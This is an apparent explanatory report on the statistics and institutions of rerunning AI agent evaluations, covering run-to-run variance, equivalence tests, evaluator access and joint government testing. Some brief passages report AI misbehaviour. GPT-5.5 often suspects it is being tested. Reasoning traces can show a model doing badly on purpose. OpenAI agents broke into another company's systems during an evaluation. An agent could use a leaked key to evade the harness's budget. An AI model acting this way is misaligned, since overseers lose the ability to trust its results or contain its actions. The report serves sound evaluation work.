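If both teams run the same system on the same tasks, an easy set of tasks raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. Run-to-run variation still affects it, because the agent may succeed at a task in one team's run and fail at it in the other's. A reproduction therefore has to allow only for run-to-run variation, while a replication with new tasks also has to allow for differences in task difficulty.

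The spread between reruns is not enough to support a claim about general ability. In an example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. If each model always gives the same answers, every rerun will produce the same two scores. But the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about five, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence of which model would score higher on another 100 questions.

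### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation with three open models in two harnesses, each at temperature 0 and at a recommended higher temperature. Each of these 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

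For all six pairs of model and harness, the standard deviation of the scores was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases variation, but it is good evidence that temperature 0 can't be relied on to remove variation.

Small differences early in an attempt can determine its outcome. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a task in Django, a Python web framework. One run then continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

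Lowering the temperature can also change the score. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives another reason not to change the temperature, using the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0 the model always picks its more probable answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions triples, so the total stays the same and more runs can no longer reduce it.

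The three models scored between 16% and 64%, and neither harness condensed long conversations, so the standard deviation of 1.5 points may not apply to a leading agent in a commercial harness. Evaluators can estimate their own standard deviation from only two runs by comparing the results task by task. If two runs of one setup disagree on D of N tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about √(D/2)/N. With 500 tasks, 112 disagreements give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Wang shows that task-level results give far more precise estimates than the spread of a few total scores.

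### Solving a task once or every time

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend three measures for repeated runs. If an agent attempts each task m times and solves a given task c times, then for that task:

- pass@1 = c/m, the chance that one attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k), the chance that all k attempts succeed

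C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. In the invented example below, two agents each attempt four tasks four times.

| Agent | Successes on the four tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 83% | 17% |

There are six ways to pick two of the erratic agent's four attempts at a task. Both attempts fail in one of the six and both succeed in another, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Two teams with matching pass@1 scores could therefore have agents that behave very differently, which would matter to a business that runs an agent unattended.

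Readers can't calculate pass^5 or pass@5 from pass@1, because some tasks are much easier than others. DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% in one harness. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% (0.344⁵) and its pass@5 about 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%.

### The gap between 64% and 61%

If one run's score in the invented case has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the teams, with one run each, has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. Two identical setups would then produce scores at least three points apart about one time in six, so the gap is unremarkable.

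Comparing results task by task gives a more sensitive test. In the earlier example, the two runs disagreed on 65 tasks, 40 in the developer's favour and 25 in the outside team's. If the setups are equivalent, each of those tasks was equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This is lower than the earlier estimate of one in six because 65 disagreements imply that the agent's score varies less between runs than the assumed 1.5 points. It is still above 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

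More runs would settle the question. To detect a true gap Δ when one run has a standard deviation σ, each side needs this many runs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. For a gap of two points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives 8.8, so each team needs nine runs. A three-point gap requires four runs per team, and a one-point gap requires 36. At $3 per attempt, nine runs of all 500 tasks would cost each team $13,500.

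The developer's record lists only one run, and the outside team cannot make up for that by doing more runs of its own. Even if the team knew its own average exactly, the developer's score would still have a standard error of 1.5 points, so only a gap above 2.9 points would be significant. The developer may also have chosen which run to publish. The best of ten runs is on average about 2.3 points above the mean of all ten, so if the developer published the best of ten and it scored 64%, a faithful reproduction would average about 61.7%.

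### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Finding no significant difference does not show that a team has reproduced a score, because a test with too little data also finds none. By that standard, the reruns with the least data would be the most likely to succeed. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing instead. The teams first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two tests, one in each direction, to try to reject the assumption that the true difference is at least that large.

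The same test can be done with a confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data. At the 5% level, two results are equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.)

If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each side does nine runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/9), or 0.71 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, or about 1.2 points. To establish agreement within two points, the whole interval must fall inside that margin, so the observed gap must be under about 0.8 points. With one run each, the interval extends 3.5 points in each direction, so even two identical scores would not establish agreement within two points.

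Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes when researchers test for both difference and equivalence. With a two-point margin, they could look like this:

| Runs per side | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | No | Yes | The results agree |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | No | No | Undecided; run more |
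| 9 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 3.7 | Yes | No | The results differ |
| 36 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes | A real difference, but too small to matter |

Nine runs per setup are slightly too few. With nine, two identical setups would pass the test about 76% of the time. An 80% chance of passing requires ten runs per setup, according to Lakens's formula.

The teams should fix the margin before they see the scores, and it should depend on how someone will use the result. A two-point margin may suit a company that wants to know roughly how good the agent is, but it is too wide to check a claim that the agent beats a competitor by two points. A one-point margin needs about 39 runs per team, which would cost each team $58,500 in the invented case. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a much wider margin of ten points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two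 languages, but by at most 4.8 points, so the scores counted as equivalent. That margin may be sensible for comparing translations, but with enough runs it would also let 56% count as a reproduction of 64%.

Published claims of equivalence often state no margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a copy that needs less memory, performs as well as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance (*Certifying Compressed Language Models*, 2026). Singh also examined public results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models on various tasks. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

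Comparing two of the outside team's own runs task by task is therefore worthwhile even when the totals match. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, a null test on two samples from the same model, in which any difference a method finds is an error in the method.

Singh's tables are useful but probably understate how many tasks an equivalence test needs. For two compressed versions of a model that disagreed on 17.7% of mathematics problems, Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give 80% power with a two-point margin. But an equivalence test consists of two tests that must both succeed. With 2,730 problems, each has an 80% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is only about 60%. Lakens's formula accounts for this and gives about 3,780 problems.

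### When the tasks are new

A replication with new tasks has a larger error than one that reuses the original tasks. Miller gives the standard error of a score p from one run on n tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n). For 64% on 500 tasks, this is 2.1 points. That figure already includes the 1.5 points of run-to-run variation, so adding them would count them twice. The choice of tasks alone accounts for √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points.

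If each team uses its own 500 tasks and runs them once, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about three points. More runs reduce only the error from variation between runs, so the standard error never falls below about 2.2 points. The teams therefore couldn't show that their scores agree within two points, however often they ran the agent. To show that, they would need about 5,000 tasks each.

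A replication rarely has to match the original score. To test a claim that an agent beats its predecessor, the outside team can run both agents on the same new tasks and compare them task by task. Much of the variation from the choice of tasks then cancels, because similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, on which two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant without task-by-task comparison. Comparing task by task lowers the threshold to eight points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between two and four.

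These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Coding tasks from the same project may also be related.

In February 2026, NIST addressed the choice between the two kinds of error in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The document distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). Miller's formula is right for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not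 in generalized accuracy. A report that two results agree or differ should therefore specify which accuracy was compared. A reproduction on the same tasks tests benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models on results from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

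The method also separates the two sources of chance for each type of question. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered each table problem more consistently, but the table problems differed more from one another. Scores would therefore vary more on the logic questions if the same questions were rerun, and more on the table problems if new questions were used.

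### What 198 questions can settle

GPQA-Diamond is so small that each question is worth half a percentage point. At a score of 80%, the standard error of one run is 2.8 points. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but these differences were not significant.

Repeated runs make smaller differences between models detectable, but only down to a limit. Miller works out an example with 198 questions and two models whose abilities on individual questions are moderately correlated. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Collecting more answers per question would never lower it below about 6.6 points.

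Epoch AI used this benchmark to check whether developers overstate their results. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own. The last column below is a 90% interval calculated from Epoch AI's standard errors.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | −2.4 to 4.8 |
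| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | −3.6 to 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | −5.5 to 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | −1.8 to 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | −2.8 to 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | −2.7 to 5.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | −4.0 to 4.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | −7.1 to 1.7 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own. But by an equivalence test with a margin of five points, only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 would pass, and with a margin of two points none would. The average difference is better evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average excess was only 0.7 points, which leaves little room for systematic inflation on this benchmark. (Mistral's published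 score came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.)

The intervals are not quite right because Epoch AI's standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, which cancels because everyone used the same 198, and leave out the run-to-run variation in the developers' scores. If Epoch AI and the developers both published 16 runs with a result for each question, the standard error of the difference between their scores might be about one point instead of two or three. Epoch AI already runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and publishes the individual answers.

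A large discrepancy is visible even on a small benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

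## Who reruns evaluations, and with what access

Epoch AI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same access as any customer, without seeing Anthropic's settings. Some other outside evaluators can also test a model before its release, read its private reasoning or examine the developer's records. They usually need the developer's permission for this, and the terms of that permission affect what they can find and publish.

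### Reruns through the public interface

Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly from philanthropic grants and donations, though some projects are commissioned. It chooses the models and benchmarks and publishes the results itself. For most of its tests, anyone can open a log of the run and see every exchange with the model, how the grader scored each answer and how many tokens the model used. Epoch leaves one mathematics benchmark out of the log viewer because of copyright. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the public can see the model's work on only ten questions.

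Outsiders can re-score much of Epoch AI's work, which is more than most developers allow. But Epoch AI cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. It runs most question-and-answer tests at each interface's default temperature with an empty system prompt, so its scores are good evidence of what a customer would get but weaker evidence about a developer's claim that relied on a special setup.

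ARC Prize and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard also publish their own tests of other organisations' models. An independent leaderboard can try harnesses that the developer had no reason to try. OpenAI cites an example from the Princeton leaderboard, where switching to the Claude Code harness changed scores and costs on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents.

### Tests by invited evaluators and governments

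METR and Apollo Research test some models at the developer's invitation, often before release. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let both organizations read its models' reasoning traces during evaluations. Apollo could see from the traces that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested, which the model's answers alone would not have shown.

The invited evaluator designs the tests, but the developer can still influence them. OpenAI sends evaluators useful guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and it supplied the malicious queries that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards. A team that tries only the developer's queries cannot tell how the safeguards would handle others. The team should report which test material came from the developer.

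Government institutes such as UK AISI and the American CAISI run similar tests with public money, so they don't need developers' fees. They still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Governments can also let others choose the tests. MeriTalk reports that specialists can submit a dataset and a task from their own field to NIST's hidden-dataset programme, and NIST tells them how leading models perform on it. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

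The kind of access an evaluator has limits the claims it can check.

| Access | What an outside team can check | What it still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The score a customer would get | Unreleased models, and abilities that refusals hide |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Signs that the model suspected a test or did badly on purpose | Anything the model did not write down |
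| Weights | The score on the team's own machines, with fixed software | The developer's harness and safeguards, unless it shares those too |
| Stored records | Grading, exclusions and calculations | Whether the system would do the same again |

### Checking the evidence without a rerun

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's safety tests. The forum is an industry body whose member firms develop leading AI models. Its "replication testing" means rerunning the developer's evaluations with the same prompts and scoring, which is reproduction in the sense used here. Assessors rarely rerun everything and more often choose results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as a model that falls just below the developer's limit for a dangerous capability. According to the UK's AISI, France's national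 evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to work out first which results matter for a decision.

The forum's other two methods don't require rerunning the evaluations. In a methodology review, assessors examine whether the tests measure the right thing. For instance, a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. In a holistic review, assessors check the developer's reasoning from its results to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

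A methodology review can find a badly designed test, but the forum acknowledges that it misses errors that appear only when the test runs, such as the clash between Node versions that spoiled 13 coding attempts.

Some evaluations cannot responsibly be rerun, so evaluators can only study the records. In August 2026, METR reported on the conduct of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. No responsible evaluator would repeat the attack to see whether the agents behaved the same way, but METR could study records of the agents' actions and their messages to one another. If the records are complete, such an investigation can establish what happened in one incident, but not how often similar agents would do the same.

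### Three institutes, one model

Government institutes have also tested the same models together to see where their methods differ. They do this through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network changed its name in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

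The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British test and 89.9% in the Singaporean test.

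The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The institutes described the updated results as aligned, but the British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. Different worked examples may explain the gap, since the American and Singaporean institutes used the same set and ended up only 0.2 points apart, while the British institute apparently used another. A question-by-question comparison with repeated runs could test this.

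The institutes also tried SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. This time they deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The scores measure how well the model's answers match the correct ones.

| Institute | Examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
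| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |

The main difference between the British and Singaporean prompts was the four examples, which may explain much of the 4.2-point gap. The American prompt differed from the British one in both reasoning and instructions, so the results don't show how much each contributed. None of the three scores is wrong. The American score is the best evidence of what the model can do with careful prompting, and the other two are closer to what a casual user might get.

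### Dividing the work

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, a study of whether results change with the language of the test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) presents the study. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the third exercise, the largest so far. The institutes mostly divided the work rather than all running the same tests.

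Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and leaked information in nine languages, and institutes from other countries helped grade the transcripts. This revealed more about grading than about whether the institutes could reproduce one another's runs. Two models also graded the transcripts. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. The human graders also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

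The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. They agreed on a baseline with two open models, 119 tasks, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings, so together they covered more than one institute could have managed. However, the main statistical analysis cannot show whether the institutes' results agreed, because it includes the benchmark, task, model, temperature, tools, prompt and token limit, but not which institute ran the test.

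The instructions for one task in the shared setup also gave the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. Agreement between the institutes' results would not have exposed it, because they used the same setup.

The report also contains an error that a reader can find without running anything. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance but had little effect on Model F's. On one benchmark, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The summary of key findings swaps the two models, so an evaluator who relied on it would worry about temperature for the wrong one.

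### Two institutes, separate software

Institutes in Singapore and South Korea came closer to a replication in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested three agents on the same 12 office tasks, six designed by each institute. In one task, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own side is considering a lawsuit. Each institute built its own software and ran every agent ten times on each task, but both used the same grading model and the same criteria for correctness and safety.

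The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion. The "adjusted" column is calculated from the published counts and treats runs that Singapore stopped for taking too many steps as failures.

| Tasks designed by | Agent | Singapore's runs | Singapore's runs, adjusted | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
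| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results differ by at most five percentage points. Part of the difference arises because Singapore stopped 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks and excluded them from its percentages, while South Korea had no stopped runs. Counting those 17 runs as failures makes the two results for Agent A identical and reduces the gap for Agent B from 4.7 points to 1.7.

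The exception is Agent B on Singapore's tasks. It met every criterion in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in South Korea. If every run had the same chance of success, a gap this large would occur about 1% of the time. Chance is somewhat more plausible because this is the largest of six gaps, but a difference in setup is the better explanation.

The agent handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's, so the gap between their results comes from tasks it did not complete correctly. The grader also had to leave out more safety criteria in South Korea's runs because the agent never reached the relevant step (5.5% for Agent B, compared with none in Singapore). Something in the Korean setup may have prevented the agent from finishing.

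Baek and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is how the agent communicated with the simulated user, a model that answers the agent's questions. In Singapore's software, the agent and the simulated user took turns automatically. In South Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything, so it may have asked less often. The institutes also used different tool servers and different limits on the length of a run. South Korea could rerun Agent B on Singapore's six tasks with automatic turns and leave everything else unchanged, which would take only 60 runs.

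Agent B met the largest share of safety criteria on both sets of tasks, whichever institute ran them, so a business that cared mostly about safety would choose it from either set of results. For correctness, Agent B came first in Singapore, but Agent A came first overall in South Korea.

### How other fields grade their laboratories

Laboratories that test drinking water or blood have long had to show that they can get the right answer. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a competent testing laboratory must do, including comparing its results with other laboratories' where possible. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisations that run such comparisons, known as proficiency tests. The organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, for instance water containing a known amount of lead, and grades each result with a score such as:

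z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory has to investigate if its score is 3 or above, or −3 or below.

If an organiser had graded the institutes' GSM8K results using the American score of 96.4% as the assigned value and a σ of one point, the British institute's z would have been −1.6, which is satisfactory. Singapore's would have been −6.5 for its first result and −0.2 for its corrected one. The institutes noticed the outlying result and found the fault, as a proficiency test is meant to prompt participants to do, but they did so informally and without agreeing in advance how large a gap would count as a failure.

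An open model suits this kind of test because all participants can confirm that they have the same files. They would also need a fixed protocol. On SQuAD2.0, the same grading would have failed the British and Singaporean institutes for choosing different prompts, even though the purpose of the exercise was to use different prompts. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that frontier capability evaluations lacked technical standards, which made assessors' results hard to compare.

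The assigned value is harder to set, because nobody knows a model's true score on a benchmark the way a chemist knows how much lead they added to a water sample. An organiser would have to use the average score from several good laboratories, which could all have made the same mistake. Testing the grading alone is easier. The organiser could send each evaluator the same 500 transcripts, 300 of which experts had established were successes, and see how many each evaluator accepted.

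### The dispute over independence

The Frontier Model Forum sees value in outside checks but would leave developers to decide when they happen and how thorough they are. It argues that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Full reruns are expensive, and some would expose trade secrets, dangerous capabilities or infrastructure that a developer cannot safely share.

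Critics reply that companies should not control the evaluation of their own models. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside evaluation has a similar problem if a developer can choose the evaluator, the model version and the timing, and can also veto the report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest.

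In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, published an open letter called *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They say leading developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. They also want each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. The Forum has an independence standard too, called AEF-1.

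These conditions answer some of the developers' objections better than others. The signatories ask evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the kind of access they had and the terms of the work. An evaluator can say that it had two weeks and no reasoning traces without revealing a secret. Findings that describe successful attacks are harder to disclose safely. OpenAI also wants detailed reports, but "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which could let a developer remove embarrassing material along with dangerous material. The evaluator could partly remedy this by marking each removal and saying who asked for it.

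The shortage of qualified evaluators is an obstacle, and requiring developers to admit several of them makes it worse in the short run. More money would help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then no longer depend on the company they were assessing, but they would still depend on the industry, particularly if the Frontier Model Forum set up the fund, as the proposal suggests.

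In the joint exercises, experts from three governments met weekly to reconcile results on simple public benchmarks, which supports the developers' point about cost and expertise. The exercises also support the case for access, because the experts found the cause of the GSM8K gap only because they could read one another's code and logs. Epoch AI had neither when it tried to explain the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Access to the developer's records therefore seems more useful to an outside evaluator than permission to run more tests.

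### Pledges and duties

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in its operations, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, the steps are voluntary and the document signalled no regulation for now.

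Under the White House pledge, the auditor assesses safety practices, so a company could probably keep the pledge without anyone rerunning a benchmark. A promise to hire an auditor also leaves open who chooses the auditor, what it may see and whether it may publish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to ensure that promised access produces useful results.

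The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Besides requiring reproducible evaluations, the code obliges signatories whose models could pose systemic risks to bring in independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The code calls for adequate access but gives little practical detail, so developers and evaluators still have to negotiate over reasoning traces, safeguards and records.

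## Rerunning evaluations on shared cloud platforms

A team with the developer's record and access to the model still needs machines to run the test. In the invented example, each of the 500 coding tasks may take up to 60 minutes, so one machine running them one at a time could need 500 hours, or about three weeks. A hundred rented machines could finish in about five hours. The developer can also share its setup as files that any customer can run on rented machines, so the outside team doesn't have to build a computing cluster.

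### One run, step by step

The outside team first downloads the task list and the container images. It should request each image by its digest. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its open-source evaluation software, Inspect, warns that the default setup and several examples use changeable names instead. The team can also tell Inspect not to build images, so that a missing image stops the run before the first task.

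The platform next starts a test sandbox for each attempt, so that files from one attempt cannot affect another. The harness stays outside the sandbox. It sends the conversation to the model, receives a command, runs it in the sandbox and returns the result to the model. The access key for the model should also stay outside, as it does in Hawk, the evaluation platform described in METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. An agent that found the key could call the model without the harness counting those tokens towards the budget.

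The platform saves a transcript as the agent works, but some default settings can distort what it saves. Inspect keeps only the last 10 MB of a command's output and still reports success, so a grader that looks for a failed test near the start of a very long log might miss it. Inspect may also repeat a command that timed out, so a command that adds a line to a file may add it twice. The team should check for these problems before it blames the agent for a failure.

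After the grader has scored the attempts, the team publishes the record, adding the platform's version and the type of machine. Harness Lab, the software that Vaghasiya and colleagues built for their audit of tool-use benchmarks, shows how a platform can help compare two runs. It matches them task by task and finds the first turn at which they differ. It can also retry only the failed tasks and recalculate the score, which is useful after a temporary fault. But teams must not retry wrong answers this way, because that inflates the score. If the developer in the invented case retried its 180 failed tasks and 18 of them succeeded, its score would rise from 64% to 67.6%.

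### Existing platforms

According to UK AISI, Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations and can run outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex. AISI says it built its own sandboxing tools because some existing ones could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. The sandboxes can run on the evaluator's own computer or cluster. With the package described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, they can instead run on a commercial cloud service while Inspect runs on a laptop.

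On a larger scale, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used the runner behind Princeton's leaderboard to test nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. The runner spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and cut the time from weeks to hours. Setting up a single benchmark could previously take someone a week, which is partly why comparable results were rare. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

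Much of the work on the runner was repairs. For example, an update to OpenAI's interface removed a setting for two models and broke several harnesses. Once somebody has fixed such a fault on a shared platform, other users don't have to find it again, but they can also inherit the platform's mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after paying for the runs that one harness for a customer-service benchmark had leaked test data to the agent. An outside team using the same harness would probably have reproduced the inflated scores.

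Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, packages each task as a folder with the instructions, the container definition, a reference solution and the tests. A user names the benchmark, the agent, the model and a cloud provider in one command, and Harbor downloads the tasks and runs them in parallel, with 32 attempts running simultaneously in its example. The user's computer spends most of its time waiting for replies, so it can manage many more attempts at once than it has processors.

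Before Harbor accepts a converted benchmark, the contributor must show that the reference solution passes for every task not excluded as faulty. The contributor also runs the same agent and model several times on both the original and converted benchmarks, and reports the two averages with their standard errors. Harbor asks for "comparable" results. Choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance would make this a proper equivalence test. Users have to be careful with agent versions, because Harbor fetches the latest release of some agents unless the user specifies one.

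Codabench, a platform for competitions and benchmarks, can run submitted programs where the data is stored. The organiser packs the task data, scoring program and instructions into one reusable file, which the paper *Codabench* calls a "bundle". Participants submit code or data, and the organiser can connect its own machines to do the computing. According to Codabench's *Compute Worker Management & Setup*, each submission gets a new container, and confidential data can stay on the organiser's machine in a folder that submissions can read but not change. A submitted program could still copy that data into its output, so the organiser must also restrict what leaves the container.

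### What a rerun costs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 60,000 coding attempts, which used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, one run of 500 tasks would use 213 million tokens, and the nine runs needed to detect a two-point gap would use about 1.9 billion.

Most of these tokens must be repeats. Two of the three models could hold at most 65,536 tokens in one conversation and the third 256,000, so the average could reach 426,000 only if the count included earlier parts of the conversation every time the harness resent them. The agents made about 31 tool calls per attempt. If the conversation grew steadily over 31 requests, it would have reached about 27,000 tokens by the end, and about 94% of the total would have been repeated text.

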